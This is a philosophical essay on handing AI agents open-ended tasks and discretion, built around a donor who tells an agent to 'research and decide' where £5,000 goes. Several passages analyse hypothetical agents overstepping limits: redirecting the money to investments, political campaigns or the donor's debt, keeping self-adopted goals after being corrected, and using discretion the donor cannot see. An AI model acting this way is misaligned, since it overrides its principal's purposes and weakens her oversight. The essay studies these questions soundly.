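# Giving AI Agents Open Discretion and Ends Rather Than Specified Tasks

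## What "research this and decide" hands over

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that plans, uses tools and takes actions over many steps to carry out an instruction. The model itself only produces text, and the tools let the agent use that text to do things such as search the web, run code, fill in a form or move money. In a specified task, such as "rename these files by date", the user decides what the agent will do. An open instruction lets the agent choose the means, a smaller goal along the way or the end itself. The principal is the person or organization the agent acts for, and the agent's discretion is the part of the decision that the principal's instruction leaves to it.

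A woman has set aside £5,000 to give to charity. She gives an AI agent access to the account, types "research this and decide", and goes to work. She has not named a cause, a country or a number of charities, or said how to judge one charity against another. She has delegated the choice of who gets the money, and with it most of what people usually mean by giving to charity thoughtfully, whereas "pay £5,000 to the hospice on Mill Road" would have delegated only the payment.

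### What the agent does with the instruction

Researchers have no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines an agent for practical purposes as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The model produces text, and the software around it treats some of that text as commands (run this search, open this page, send this payment), executes them, and adds the results to what the model reads next. This loop repeats until the model produces a final message or a question for the user.

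The agent first has to interpret the instruction. "This" presumably means the £5,000 and the giving of it, but it is unclear whether she wants one charity or several, or whether she wants the money to go today. The agent settles these points using the wording, any records it has about her, and the tendencies the model acquired in training. Then it breaks the job into sub-goals: list causes, find charities that work on them, check that each is registered, and see how each takes donations. Next it searches, and the pages it happens to open and the point at which it stops limit which charities it can choose from.

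Comparing the charities is harder because the woman didn't say how to measure them, so the agent has to choose. It might rank them by lives saved per pound, distance from the donor's home, running costs or how well they write about themselves, and that choice may largely determine which one it picks. The agent then makes the donation. People can set in advance what an agent may do and have it alert them when it needs their approval, according to Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*, and a running log records each step. Companies already sell always-on personal agents of this kind to professionals and small businesses, some for as little as $20 a month. If the woman has switched approvals off, the agent pays without asking her. Finally, it chooses what to include in its report of what it did.

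In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) argue that anyone who delegates in ordinary language unavoidably hands over discretion along with the task, because a short request never defines exactly how to carry it out. They say the agent uses this discretion in interpreting and planning, in acting, and in reporting back. The last of these is easy to overlook. When they showed 73 experienced users scenarios of agents departing from users' expectations, the users rated the more severe failures as harder to notice, though these ratings are perceptions rather than measured detection rates. Still, a donor who sees only a tidy paragraph about her new charity is badly placed to find out what the agent left out.

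An agent can do all this alone, though in practice most run for short stretches. Anthropic found that in Claude Code, its programming agent, the median stretch of work before the agent stops lasts around 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Newer users let the agent run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%, though they also interrupt more often. These figures all come from one company's coding product last winter.

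An agent may do in ten minutes what would take a person two evenings, so its running time is a poor guide to how big a job it can take on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures tasks by how long they take people. Its best-known figure is the length of task that a model completes about half the time. In November 2026, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

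The same update has a less flattering side. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged not one of them useful; models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The gains are clearest where a computer can check the answer, as it can with code and mathematics. Choosing a charity looks much more like scoring arguments than like fixing code, so the week-long figure probably flatters what the agent can do for this donor. (It can certainly do the reading.)

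Agents also stop on their own. By Anthropic's count, 35% of Claude Code's pauses were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, though Claude itself classified the pauses. So the woman might come home to find that the agent has listed three charities and asked which she prefers, handing back much of the discretion she gave it. By telling it to "decide," she asked it to choose for itself, and the rest of the example assumes it does.

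### Intention as a partial plan

Whether the agent's payment carries out anything she intended depends on what an intention is. One long-standing philosophical view treats an intention as a bundle of desires and beliefs, so to intend to give is, roughly, to want to give and to believe that one's actions will bring it about. Bratman rejected this view in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). "We are planning creatures," he wrote, and he treated intentions as a distinct kind of state that belongs to our plans for the future. He developed this idea, known as the planning theory of intention, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987).

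On this theory, an intention settles a question. A person torn between two equally attractive options can settle on one, and the matter is then closed for her even though her desires and beliefs favour neither. Intentions also have to fit together in a way that desires do not. Bratman's example is a man who wants to play basketball and finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. He can rationally want both, but it would be irrational to intend both because he could not carry out the plan.

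Plans are also partial. People have limited time and attention, so they settle the outline first and fill in the rest as they go, a point that underlies Bratman's (2014) lecture on acting together. Someone who intends an end comes under pressure to settle on means to it before it is too late, and to rule out options that would get in its way. Merely believing that something will happen creates no such pressure. *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention* (Bratman 2008) gives the example of a man who believes he will offend someone at a party because he is socially awkward. This belief does not set him looking for ways to offend people, as an intention to offend would.

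The donor fits this description well. Once she intends to give the £5,000 to charity, the money is no longer available for a new kitchen, and she has to work out whom to give it to. Nearly everything else about the gift is still open. Normally she would settle the rest herself, perhaps over several weekends and with some changes of mind. In the cases Bratman starts from, the person who holds the partial plan later completes it. Here she holds the plan and a piece of software completes it. This is stranger than it looks, since completing the plan herself is ordinarily a large part of what makes it hers.

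### Acting for someone and acting with someone

People do complete each other's plans, and Bratman has a theory of that as well. He asks what distinguishes two friends who walk down Fifth Avenue together from a stranger who happens to keep pace beside them. Nobody bumps into anybody, and all three may know what the others are doing, but only the friends have a shared intention. On Bratman's account, a shared intention consists of ordinary intentions that two people hold and that interlock in the right way.

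Each friend has to intend that *they* walk, which is more than intending to walk while expecting the other to come along. Each also has to intend that it happen partly because of the other's intention. A gangster who says "we're going for a walk" and drags his victim down the street intends that they walk, but he intends it to happen whatever the victim intends, so they have no shared intention. Two people who mean to go to New York together can still share an intention if one plans to drive and the other plans to take the train, since their plans may conflict at first. But each has to intend that their plans for getting there eventually fit together, which rules out tricking the other onto the train. All this also has to be common knowledge between them, meaning that each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

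Bratman adds that each will be ready to help the other when it takes little effort, that each keeps the intention only as long as the other does, and that they adjust to each other as they go. He considers the full set of conditions sufficient for a shared intention but allows that there may be other ways to have one. Margaret Gilbert, his main opponent here, thinks that people who act together always owe each other something, so neither may simply leave. Bratman regards such obligations as common but not essential. This dispute matters for AI agents because, on Gilbert's view, an agent could act together with a person only if it could owe that person something, and it is far from clear that present systems can.

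The theory, however, does not cover delegation. Bratman limits himself to small groups in which nobody has authority over anybody else, which he describes in the lecture as "Duets and quartets rather than orchestras with conductors". He set that limit to keep the subject manageable, and it does not by itself show that delegating differs from acting together. Settling that requires checking whether delegation meets the theory's conditions.

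If the woman and her brother decide to give £5,000 together, and she leans towards the hospice and he towards flood relief, neither can go ahead until they find something both can accept. If an AI agent takes the brother's place, she has no subplan about the recipient for its choice to mesh with, because leaving the recipient to the agent means not having one. The dependence is also uneven. If she decides not to give after all, the agent has nothing left to carry out, but if the agent crashes, she still intends to give and will find some other way to choose. The agent is also not one of the givers, since the gift it pays is supposed to be hers alone.

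When one party acts *for* another, what it does counts as the other's doing, because the other handed the work over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work, and notes that it is usually a one-way request. Authority here means the power to act in the principal's name, so that the act takes effect as hers. Parties can share an intention without transferring authority in this way.

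The line between delegating and acting jointly is not always clear. If the agent suggests three charities and discusses their merits with the user, this starts to look like joint deliberation, though one side can still overrule the other. People also often delegate within a joint project. The brother and sister may agree to give together and then leave the choice to him, so that he acts both with her and for her.

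Under Bratman's theory, it is unclear whether an AI agent can have intentions, and so whether it can share one. Bratman identifies intentions by the roles they play in planning and by the norms that go with those roles. A system that holds a goal over many steps, looks for means to it and drops options that conflict with it plays something like those roles, but whether it accepts any norms is a separate question. A system can act for someone whether or not it has intentions. For example, nobody supposes that a bank's standing order intends anything, but the payments it makes count as the account holder's own.

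A standing order clearly carries out the account holder's intention, because the account holder chose the payee, the sum and the date. The donor who typed "research this and decide" chose very little. If the agent sends the whole £5,000 to a charity she had never heard of, which runs eye clinics abroad, she did not intend that payment in the way she would have intended one to the hospice. Perhaps she intended something more general, of which this payment is one instance, or intended that the agent decide for her. If she intended either of these, does the payment carry out her intention, or has the agent's choice taken its place?

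A further question is whether the agent is acting for the donor, which it might do even if it carries out no particular intention of hers. Suppose it concludes that the money would do more good after ten years in an investment fund, or in the hands of a political campaign, and sends it there. It has used the access she gave it, done research and made a decision, but she set the money aside for charity. At what point between choosing among charities and replacing her purpose with another does the agent stop acting on her behalf and begin to act for itself?

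## Means, subsidiary ends and ends: what an instruction can leave open

The donor who typed "research this and decide" could have left either more or less of the decision to the agent. The table lists six instructions she might have typed about the £5,000, each leaving more to the agent than the one above it.

| Instruction | What the donor settles | What the agent settles | When the agent has failed |
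|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay £50 a month to the hospice on Mill Road" | Recipient, sum and timing | Hardly anything, perhaps the day of the month | A payment is late, short or goes elsewhere |
| "Find the cheapest way to send the hospice £5,000" | Recipient, sum and measure | The method of payment | A reasonable search would have turned up a cheaper way |
| "Pick the best malaria charity" | The cause | What "best" means, and the recipient | The charity does not work on malaria, or is worse than another on any sensible measure |
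| "Research and decide which charity" | That a charity gets the money, after some research | The cause, the measure and the recipient | The recipient is not a charity, or the agent did no real research |
| "Do some good with it" | That the money does some good | Whom to help, how, and whether to use a charity at all | The money helps nobody, and the agent had no good reason to think it would |
| "Do what you like with it" | Nothing beyond handing over the money | Everything | It is hard to say what failure would be |

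The steps between rows differ in size. When the instruction changes from the monthly payment to the cheapest transfer, the donor gives up only the choice of payment method, which she probably never cared about. She also still supplies the measure, because "cheapest" means the lowest fees, and anyone can check the answer by adding them up. "Best" comes with no measure, so the agent again has to choose one before it can find out which charity is best. Under "research and decide which charity" it chooses the cause as well, and under "do some good with it" it could do what she asked by paying a neighbour's heating bill.

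What counts as failure changes too. The donor can check the hospice payments against her bank statement, but the statement is much less useful for checking whether the agent researched and decided, since a payment to a charity looks the same whether the agent compared forty of them or took the first search result. *A Logic of Delegation* (Norman and Reed, 2009), a formal theory of how one agent hands responsibility to another, uses a distinction from the philosopher Charles Hamblin. An agent satisfies an instruction *extensionally* if what it calls for comes about, by whatever route. The agent satisfies it *whole-heartedly* if, at every moment after receiving it, the agent has a partial strategy for fulfilling it and acts on that strategy. A partial strategy is a set of possible courses of action, all of which end in fulfilment, and the agent narrows the set as it goes.

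Suppose the agent takes the first malaria charity it finds, which happens to be the best one. It has satisfied the instruction extensionally, but Hamblin would not count this as whole-hearted satisfaction, because "It only came about by accident". Another agent might compare the charities carefully and choose one that collapses a month later through a fraud nobody could have spotted, and the donor might reasonably say that it did everything it could. For the monthly payment, judging the outcome and judging the agent's conduct will nearly always give the same verdict. The more an instruction leaves open, the more outcomes would satisfy it extensionally, and the more any complaint from the donor has to be about how the agent chose.

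### The task as an action and a goal

The best-known theory of delegation to software comes from Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone. In *Towards a Theory of Delegation for Agent-Based Systems* (1998), they argued that nobody can explain what it means for a program to act on someone's behalf without first explaining delegation. In their account, A delegates to B when A wants something that B can do and makes B's doing it part of A's own plan. This account fits a donor who has a partial plan and needs someone to complete it.

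A hands over a task, which *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) defines as a pair, (α, g), of an action and the goal it should bring about. The paper pairs the two because anyone who delegates an action also delegates some result of it, and anyone who delegates a goal also delegates at least one action that will produce it, even without knowing which action.

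Falcone and Castelfranchi describe a specified task as closed delegation and an open instruction as open delegation, with most instructions somewhere in between. A principal can also leave open whether to act. For example, "send the £5,000 to flood relief if there is a real need" specifies the cause and the sum, but the agent has to judge what a real need is and whether one has arisen.

Open delegation is convenient for people who are busy or lack expertise. Falcone and Castelfranchi add that the principal often could not close the task even if she tried, because doing it well takes local and up-to-date knowledge. For example, the cheapest way to send £5,000 depends on this week's fees. They also think that delegation to an autonomous agent is never completely closed, since the agent has at least to monitor and adjust its own actions. Even with the hospice payment, somebody has to decide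 what happens when the payment date falls on a bank holiday.

An open task includes jobs that the instruction may never mention, such as looking for a plan and choosing between plans. Falcone and Castelfranchi call these meta-actions, and on their account the agent, B, becomes more autonomous as the delegator, A, hands over more decisions. They distinguish executive autonomy, where B decides only how to carry out A's plan, from planning autonomy, where B chooses its own plan for A's goal, and goal autonomy, where B may find its own goals. The monthly payment involves executive autonomy, and the cheapest transfer involves planning autonomy. "Research and decide which charity" is harder to classify, because the donor has set a goal so loosely that the agent can hardly plan for it without first deciding what it means.

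They also distinguish strict from weak delegation. In strict delegation both sides agree: B believes it can do the task, intends to do it and is committed to A. In weak delegation A merely relies on something B would do anyway, as a commuter relies on the bus driver, and B need not have a mind at all. An AI agent doesn't fit neatly into either category. The donor told the agent what to do, so she has done more than rely on it, but if it has no beliefs or intentions, the delegation isn't strict. The parts of the theory used here, the pair and the distinction between open and closed delegation, apply either way.

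### Delegating an action and delegating a result

Norman and Reed object to pairing an action with an outcome, because they think a principal can delegate an action without a particular outcome, or an outcome without a particular action. Their logic therefore has two symbols. T(y, α) means that agent y is responsible for performing action α, and S(y, A) means that y is responsible for bringing about state of affairs A. "Pay £50 a month to the hospice" delegates an action, and "see that the hospice has £600 a year from me" delegates an outcome.

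Falcone and Castelfranchi could reply that whoever delegates a payment also delegates a result, namely that somebody has paid. This preserves their pairing of action and result only by making it true of every task, and it blurs a difference that matters to the donor. Suppose she promised a dying friend that she would pay the hospice £50 on the first of every month. She wants the payments themselves, so an agent that sends £600 once a year to save on fees has let her down, although the hospice gets the same money. If she only wanted the hospice to have £600 a year, the same agent has improved on her instruction. An agent can safely change the action only if it knows what result the principal wanted from it.

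A principal can also delegate a result and still limit the action. Norman and Reed call such a limit a guard condition. Their example is a manager who tells someone to write a report and not to delegate the work. They note that a guard can also set the means or the timescale. The donor might say "find the best malaria charity, but don't pay it until Friday".

Their logic also covers what the principal is responsible for once the agent has acted. As an axiom they adopt the old legal maxim that whoever acts through another acts himself:

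S(x, S(y, A)) → S(x, A)

In words, if the donor is responsible for the agent's being responsible for some outcome, she is responsible for that outcome. So it matters how the outcome is described. Under two of their other rules, logically equivalent outcomes carry the same responsibility, and responsibility for "A and B" is responsibility for each. Suppose A entails B, as "an eye charity has the money" entails "a charity has the money". Then A is equivalent to "A and B", so S(x, A) gives S(x, A and B), and that gives S(x, B). Responsibility passes from the specific outcome to the general one, but no rule takes it the other way. If the donor asked only for some charity to have the money, the logic makes her responsible for that, but it does not follow that she is responsible for the eye charity's having it.

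Norman and Reed test how far responsibility reaches with the example of a consultant who releases a patient from a psychiatric ward, after which the patient goes home and kills his family. They accept an axiom that makes the consultant responsible for the killings becoming possible, which matters for negligence. A stronger axiom would allow the consultant to be responsible for the killings themselves, but they doubt that most legal systems would accept it. A donor whose agent sends her money somewhere terrible is in a worse position than the consultant, because she asked the agent to act and the consultant asked nothing of the patient. But if she only left the choice open, the comparison has some force.

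"Do what you like with it" raises a different doubt, about whether the donor has delegated anything. Longin and Nguyen, in *Delegation as a communicative act*, analyse delegation as a kind of request in which one party intends another to perform an action so that some goal comes about, and also gives the other a permission it did not have before. For example, a car owner who asks a mechanic for a repair makes it permissible for the mechanic to work on the car. Permission alone is not enough, because a person can allow something without asking for it. "Do what you like with it" sounds much more like permission than a request. This would explain why failure is so hard to define for it, since the agent can hardly fail to do what the donor asked if she asked for nothing.

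### Help beyond the instruction

An agent trying to be helpful can also take more latitude than the principal gave it. Falcone and Castelfranchi sort the ways an agent can take up a task into levels of help, and *Redefining User Expectations* (Cantucci, Falcone and Marini, 2024) adds a level for doing less than the task requires. The levels are easiest to tell apart when the instruction is closed, such as paying the hospice £50 a month.

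An agent that sets up the monthly payment and does nothing else gives *literal help*. One that makes the first payment and stops gives *sub help*, since it does only part of the task. An agent gives *over-help* when it does more than the principal asked without changing her plan, for example by setting up the payment and also preparing the Gift Aid declaration, which lets a British charity reclaim £12.50 in tax on each £50. It gives *critical help* when it gets the result she wanted by a different plan. For example, if the hospice's card processor charges a flat fee per payment, the agent might send £150 by bank transfer each quarter.

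*Critical over-help* combines the two. The agent might discover that the donor's employer matches payroll gifts and move her payments to payroll, so that the hospice gets £100 a month. In *hyper-critical help*, the agent serves some other interest that the principal had not taken into account, without performing the action or achieving the result. For example, it notices that she is paying 24% interest on a credit card and puts the £50 a month toward that debt instead.

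The instruction determines which level of help a payment counts as. A gift to eye clinics abroad is literal help if the donor typed "research and decide which charity", but at best hyper-critical help if she asked for payments to the hospice, and then she would be right to be furious. The more open the instruction, the more counts as literal help, and under "do what you like with it" almost nothing could go beyond the request.

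Falcone and Castelfranchi expect most of these departures to be welcome, because people usually want a helper to show initiative. In *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (2000), they say that a really helpful agent must often go beyond the literal request. They see two kinds of reason why a principal might still object. The change may damage her goals, either because it clashes with other parts of her plan (the quarterly £150 leaves her account the day before the rent does) or because she knows it will not have the effect the agent expects. Or she may feel that the agent was not entitled to make the change, even if it turned out well. They define entitlement as common knowledge between the two that the principal is committed not to oppose the agent's action or even be astonished by it.

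Some experimental evidence suggests that people separate these two complaints. Cantucci and colleagues had 84 people tour a virtual museum run by a robot, which first asked each of them about their taste in art, how much detail they wanted and how crowded a room they could tolerate. Everyone then took a literal-help tour and a critical-help tour, in random order. People liked the critical-help tour slightly more, rating it 3.52 out of 5 against 3.17, but were less satisfied with how well the robot's choices matched the tastes they had described, at 3.48 against 3.82. Both gaps are about a third of a point, which is small given that individual ratings typically varied by about a full point, and the stakes were low. Still, the same people preferred the critical-help tour and were less satisfied with how the robot had chosen it, which is roughly the difference between a complaint about results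 and a complaint about entitlement.

All the levels assume that the agent is trying to help. Falcone and Castelfranchi deliberately leave out agents with goals of their own. One agent might pay off the donor's credit card for her sake, and another because it is disposed to favour paying off debts. Their scheme cannot distinguish the two, since both would make the same payment.

### Two things called a means

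"Planning autonomy" suggests that the principal sets the end and the agent looks for the means. But "means" covers two relations, and the difference matters for the charity instructions. *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins, 1976), a paper on Aristotle's account of practical reasoning, separates them. In the first, the end is settled and specific, and the means brings it about, as a drug relieves pain or a cloak keeps someone warm. In the second, the thing's existence "counts in itself as the partial or total realization of the end". Wiggins calls such a thing a constituent of the end.

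A couple might celebrate their anniversary by taking a taxi to a restaurant for dinner. The taxi is a means to the celebration, while the dinner is much or all of it. They could take a bus instead without changing anything they care about. Replacing the dinner with a walk on the beach would change how they celebrate, and in choosing between the two they are working out what they want the evening to be.

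The distinction matters in an old dispute over what people reason about when they decide what to do. Aristotle says that we deliberate about what contributes to ends, not about ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. Instrumentalism, a similar modern view, holds that all reasons for action are means-end reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions* describes it as the default in contemporary philosophy, though much criticised. Aurel Kolnai took the opposite side in his early 1960s essay *Deliberation Is of Ends*. He thought that deliberation in the full sense concerns which of the things we care about to pursue when they compete.

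Wiggins's distinction makes it possible to accept both. If "what contributes to an end" includes the end's constituents, then someone deliberating about what contributes to her end may also be working out what that end is. On Wiggins's reading, Aristotle thought that finding and specifying the end was partly an intellectual problem that belonged to practical wisdom.

Henry Richardson developed this into a full theory. In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends*, he argues that people can settle their ends rationally, against the common assumption that reasoning only selects means to ends already set by desire. His central idea is specification. One end specifies another if achieving the narrower end would always achieve the broader one too, and the narrower one adds relevant detail such as who, where, when or how. For example, "help people in this town who are dying" specifies "help people".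 In his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*, he says that it often helps to make an end more concrete before acting on it, and he asks how a person can do so without being arbitrary. His answer draws on practical wisdom, and he stresses that a person's other ends, some of which may conflict, affect how best to specify any one of them. If the donor also cares about her town and distrusts large organisations, the hospice is a better specification of "give to charity" for her than an international fund.

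Richardson asks whether ordinary people ever reason all the way up to their ultimate ends or whether philosophers invented the exercise, and he answers with examples. The donor in the charity case can reason about an end without going that far. To give £5,000 thoughtfully, she has to decide what she wants her giving to do, even if she never asks what her life is for.

To choose a charity for a donor who wants to do good, the agent may have to settle part of her end as well as find the means to it. An instrumentalist might say that it is only looking for means, because each charity would cause a certain amount of good and the agent has to find the one that causes the most. But suppose £5,000 would restore the sight of a hundred people or save one child's life. The agent can research both figures, and they may both be right, but it can't look up on any charity's website how many people's sight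 is worth as much to this donor as one child's life. To choose, it has to adopt some answer, which makes her end more specific than she made it. She might have refused that answer if the agent had asked her.

So "research and decide which charity" usually leaves the agent to specify an end as well as find the means. How much it leaves open depends on what else the agent knows. If she keeps a note reading "lives saved per pound, nothing else matters", she has specified the end herself, and the agent's job comes close to finding the cheapest transfer. If the agent has no such note and no access to her past giving, it lacks the other ends that Richardson would have her consult. It still has to pay somebody, so it will specify her end using something other than what she cares about. Whether she could then call the result wrong by any standard is a separate question.

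### Testing whether an end is subsidiary

An agent working on an open instruction will adopt narrower goals that the donor never mentioned, such as "find a good eye charity". These are harmless as long as they stay subsidiary, meaning that the agent holds them because they serve or spell out what she asked for. A simple test is whether the agent would drop the narrower goal if it stopped serving the higher one. Suppose the agent has chosen a malaria charity and then reads that the charity has closed its malaria programme. If it looks for another, supporting that charity was a subsidiary end. If it pays regardless, either it has made a mistake or supporting that charity has become a goal in its own right. People can run this test on an AI agent by giving it the same instruction many times, adding news of the closure in half the runs, and comparing where the money goes.

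The test is harder to apply to a constituent. Suppose an agent is told to "do some good with it" and settles on restoring people's sight. It could discover that a particular clinic's operations don't work, and drop the clinic. But it could hardly discover that restoring sight has stopped being good, so nothing seems able to make it drop that goal. An agent that had simply adopted sight as its own cause would look the same. For constituents, then, the test should vary what the donor accepts. If she says "I meant people round here", an agent that holds restoring sight as a specification of her goal will give it up, even though nothing it believed about eye clinics was false. An agent that keeps arguing for the clinics after that, or quietly pays them, has stopped treating restoring sight as subsidiary to her goal.

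Investment raises a different problem. Suppose an agent told to do some good with the £5,000 decides to invest it first so that it can do more good later. At 5% a year, the fund would be worth about £8,100 after ten years and £13,300 after twenty. Each year the agent reconsiders, concludes that waiting will still pay for more good than giving now, and waits. Each year it also says, when asked, that it would sell if growing the fund stopped serving that purpose, and it may well be right. Growing the fund therefore keeps passing the test even though the money hasn't helped anyone.

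The agent might have good reasons to wait, and some human donors also wait. But the test only covers what the agent would do if circumstances changed, and here they may never change. It is better to ask whether the agent can name a condition that will probably be met and under which it would spend the money. "When the fund reaches £10,000" is such a condition, and at 5% it would take a little over fourteen years. Growing the fund is still a means to doing good if the agent can name such a condition and keeps to it, but in practice it has become the end if the agent can only say that a better moment might come.

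## Discretion under a standard and discretion without one

The donor comes home to find that her £5,000 has gone to eye clinics abroad. She can say she dislikes the choice, but she needs a standard to measure it against before she can say the agent chose wrongly. Her instruction gave the agent discretion, and a standard may or may not govern how the agent uses it.

Let O be the set of options the instruction leaves open, and let P be the options in O that the standard does not count as wrong. If P contains one option, the agent may need a lot of judgment to find it but has no say in which one it is. If P contains several options but not all of O, the agent makes a mistake only if it chooses outside P. If P is the same as O, the agent has discretion without a standard, and no choice from O can be a mistake.

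### Dworkin's sergeant

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished discretion under a standard from discretion without one in an argument about judges. *The Model of Rules* (Dworkin, 1967) compares discretion to the hole in a doughnut, which exists only because something surrounds it. So it always makes sense to ask whose restrictions surround a person's discretion. Dworkin thinks people use the word "discretion" in three senses.

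If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to take his five most experienced men on patrol, and it is hard to tell who they are, people may say the order left the sergeant discretion, meaning that he had to use judgment to apply it. At other times they mean that nobody can overrule the decision, as when a baseball umpire decides whether the runner or the ball reached second base first. Dworkin calls both of these weak senses, since the sergeant and the umpire each have a standard they can fail to meet. In the strong sense, the authority in question has set no standard that controls the decision. The sergeant has strong discretion if the lieutenant tells him to pick any five men he likes.

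The two kinds of discretion differ in what the lieutenant can complain about afterwards. If he asked for the most experienced men and the sergeant took a recruit ahead of a veteran, the sergeant has not carried out the order. If he said "any five" and got five recruits, he may think the choice stupid or spiteful, but the sergeant did as he was told. Dworkin stresses that strong discretion is not a licence, because ordinary standards of sense and fairness still apply to the sergeant, even though they don't come from the lieutenant's order.

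Dworkin wanted to show that judges lack strong discretion. When legal rules don't settle a case, he argued, principles still bind the judge, who has to weigh them against each other. He was arguing mainly against the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that the law sometimes gives no answer and judges then have to make new law.

### Between a whim and a rule

Hart wrote *Discretion* (2013) in 1956 for a faculty group at Harvard, but it wasn't published until long after his death. In *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay*, Shaw describes finding it in the papers of two Harvard professors. Hart told the group that their main difficulty might be working out which questions they were trying to answer, and the question he put first was what discretion is.

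Hart placed discretion between two kinds of choice, which he illustrated with domestic examples. Someone who takes a martini over a sherry because she likes it better is not exercising discretion, because she offers no principle to justify the choice. Someone who wants to sharpen a pencil and finds a knife, three spoons and two forks in the drawer isn't exercising it either, because the knife is the only sensible choice.

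Hart's main example is a young hostess deciding whether to use her best knives at her first dinner party. The knives are beautiful old silver, but heavy and blunt, some guests may find them showy, and one guest is an elderly judge with shaky hands. She thinks through what might go wrong and asks an experienced friend, who advises the second-best set. No answer is clearly right. Her aim, a successful party, is vague, although an ugly table or uncomfortable guests would plainly defeat it. She can't be sure of the consequences, and she has no rule for trading beauty against comfort. Hart thought "wise" and "sound" fitted such decisions better than "right" and "wrong". The hostess can point to the party's success, or she can justify her decision by describing how carefully she reached it, and that justification can hold even if the party goes badly.

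Hart and Dworkin use "discretion" differently. If a sergeant is told to take any five men and takes the five nearest the door, Dworkin would say he has strong discretion, while Hart would say he exercises none. An AI agent makes the choice itself under either usage, so what matters is whether a standard governs the choice and how closely. A sergeant told to take the most experienced men can check their service records, but the hostess has no such record to check for what makes a party successful. The standard "best charity" is much closer to the hostess's than to the sergeant's.

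Hart also distinguished avowed discretion, which lawmakers openly give an official, from tacit discretion, which an official discovers when a rule fails to settle a case. For example, a rule banning vehicles from a park may be written with cars and buses in mind, leaving unclear whether a child may drive an electric toy car there. Shaw explains that Hart thought such gaps arise because lawmakers cannot foresee every fact and have not fully settled what they want.

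Donors have the same limits. A donor who tells an agent to "research and decide" grants it discretion openly. One who says "give it to a local charity" seems to grant much less, but the agent might find a national charity with a day centre on her street. If she has never considered whether that counts as local, the agent has to decide, and she may not learn that the question came up. This tacit discretion is harder for a principal to oversee, because she has no reason to check how the agent used it.

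### Many options, no review, no standard

When people say that an agent has "a lot of discretion", they may mean that it has many options, that nobody reviews its choice, or that no standard governs the choice. Any of these can occur without the others.

| Instruction | Options | Who can stop the payment | Can the agent choose wrongly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pay the registered charity with the lowest running costs, no need to check with me" | Every registered charity | Nobody | Yes, if another charity has lower costs |
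| "Pay the hospice or the lifeboats, I don't mind which, no need to check with me" | Two | Nobody | Not between those two |
| "Pick any of these forty and show me before you pay" | Forty | The donor | Not among the forty, though she can still refuse |

People can easily confuse review with standards when using an AI agent, because approval settings are so visible. If the donor switches approvals off, she changes who can stop a payment, but the same payments would still be wrong, just as an umpire's wrong call is still wrong when it stands. An agent makes this mistake if it treats permission to pay without asking as permission to pay whomever it likes, and a donor makes it if she thinks she can't complain because she gave up the right to approve payments first.

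An agent's decision is also often final without anyone intending it to be. The umpire's calls are final under the rules of baseball, but the donor's agent has the final decision only because it sends the transfer while she is at work and the bank may not be able to get the money back. This makes her standard harder to enforce, but she can still use it to say what went wrong.

### Whose standard "use your judgment" refers to

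"Pick the best of these three" sets a standard, even if the donor hasn't spelled it out. "Pick any of these three" sets no standard for choosing among them, though paying a fourth charity would still be wrong. "Use your judgment" is ambiguous, because it could mean applying the donor's standard or the agent's own.

Suppose she cares most about causes near her home, the agent's own standard is lives saved per pound, and she types "pick a charity, use your judgment". She may want the agent to apply her standard. It would then use its judgment to find out which local charities are well run and which could make good use of £5,000, much as the sergeant uses judgment to find the experienced men. Or she may want the agent to apply its own standard, deciding what matters in giving as well as which charity best achieves it.

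Say the agent gives the money to a malaria charity, which can expect to save about one child's life with it. This is an excellent choice by the agent's standard but a serious mistake by hers. A hospice doesn't try to save lives, so a ranking by lives saved per pound puts it at the bottom however well it looks after the dying. But if she wanted the agent to use its own standard, it would be wrong to pay the hospice because she would probably like that, just as a friend you asked for an honest opinion would be wrong to give the one they think you want.

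The words alone don't show which she meant, but her reason for delegating may. If she was short of time, she probably wanted what she would have chosen herself with a free weekend. If she wrote "I always give to whatever is on my doorstep, so use your judgment this time", she wanted a choice that didn't follow her usual standard.

Without evidence of that kind, the agent has good reason to assume that she meant her own standard, because it is her money and the two possible errors affect her differently. If the agent wrongly applies her standard, the hospice gets a gift she is happy with, and she misses a challenge to her habits. If it wrongly applies its own, her savings go to something she would not have chosen. The first error could also mean that a child dies who might have lived. That is a serious reason to tell her about malaria before she gives, but it is not evidence about what she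 meant by "judgment".

The agent may also have had no way of learning that she prefers local causes. Its choice would still fail her standard, even though the agent may have reached it sensibly. Hart distinguished in this way between a justified decision and a successful one.

It could also have asked the donor first. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, points out that an AI system faced with an underspecified request may ask a question, answer tentatively, refuse or offer something more limited. Razeghi argues that a general principle rarely settles by itself how it applies to a particular case, and that choosing among these responses is part of applying it. So an agent that pays the malaria charity without asking has already decided whose standard counts. Razeghi adds that such choices appear only when a model produces its own responses, so tests that have it compare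 ready-made answers can miss them. If the donor showed her agent two finished payments and asked which was better, she would learn how it ranks charities, but not how often it would have checked with her before paying.

### A case from the training of language models

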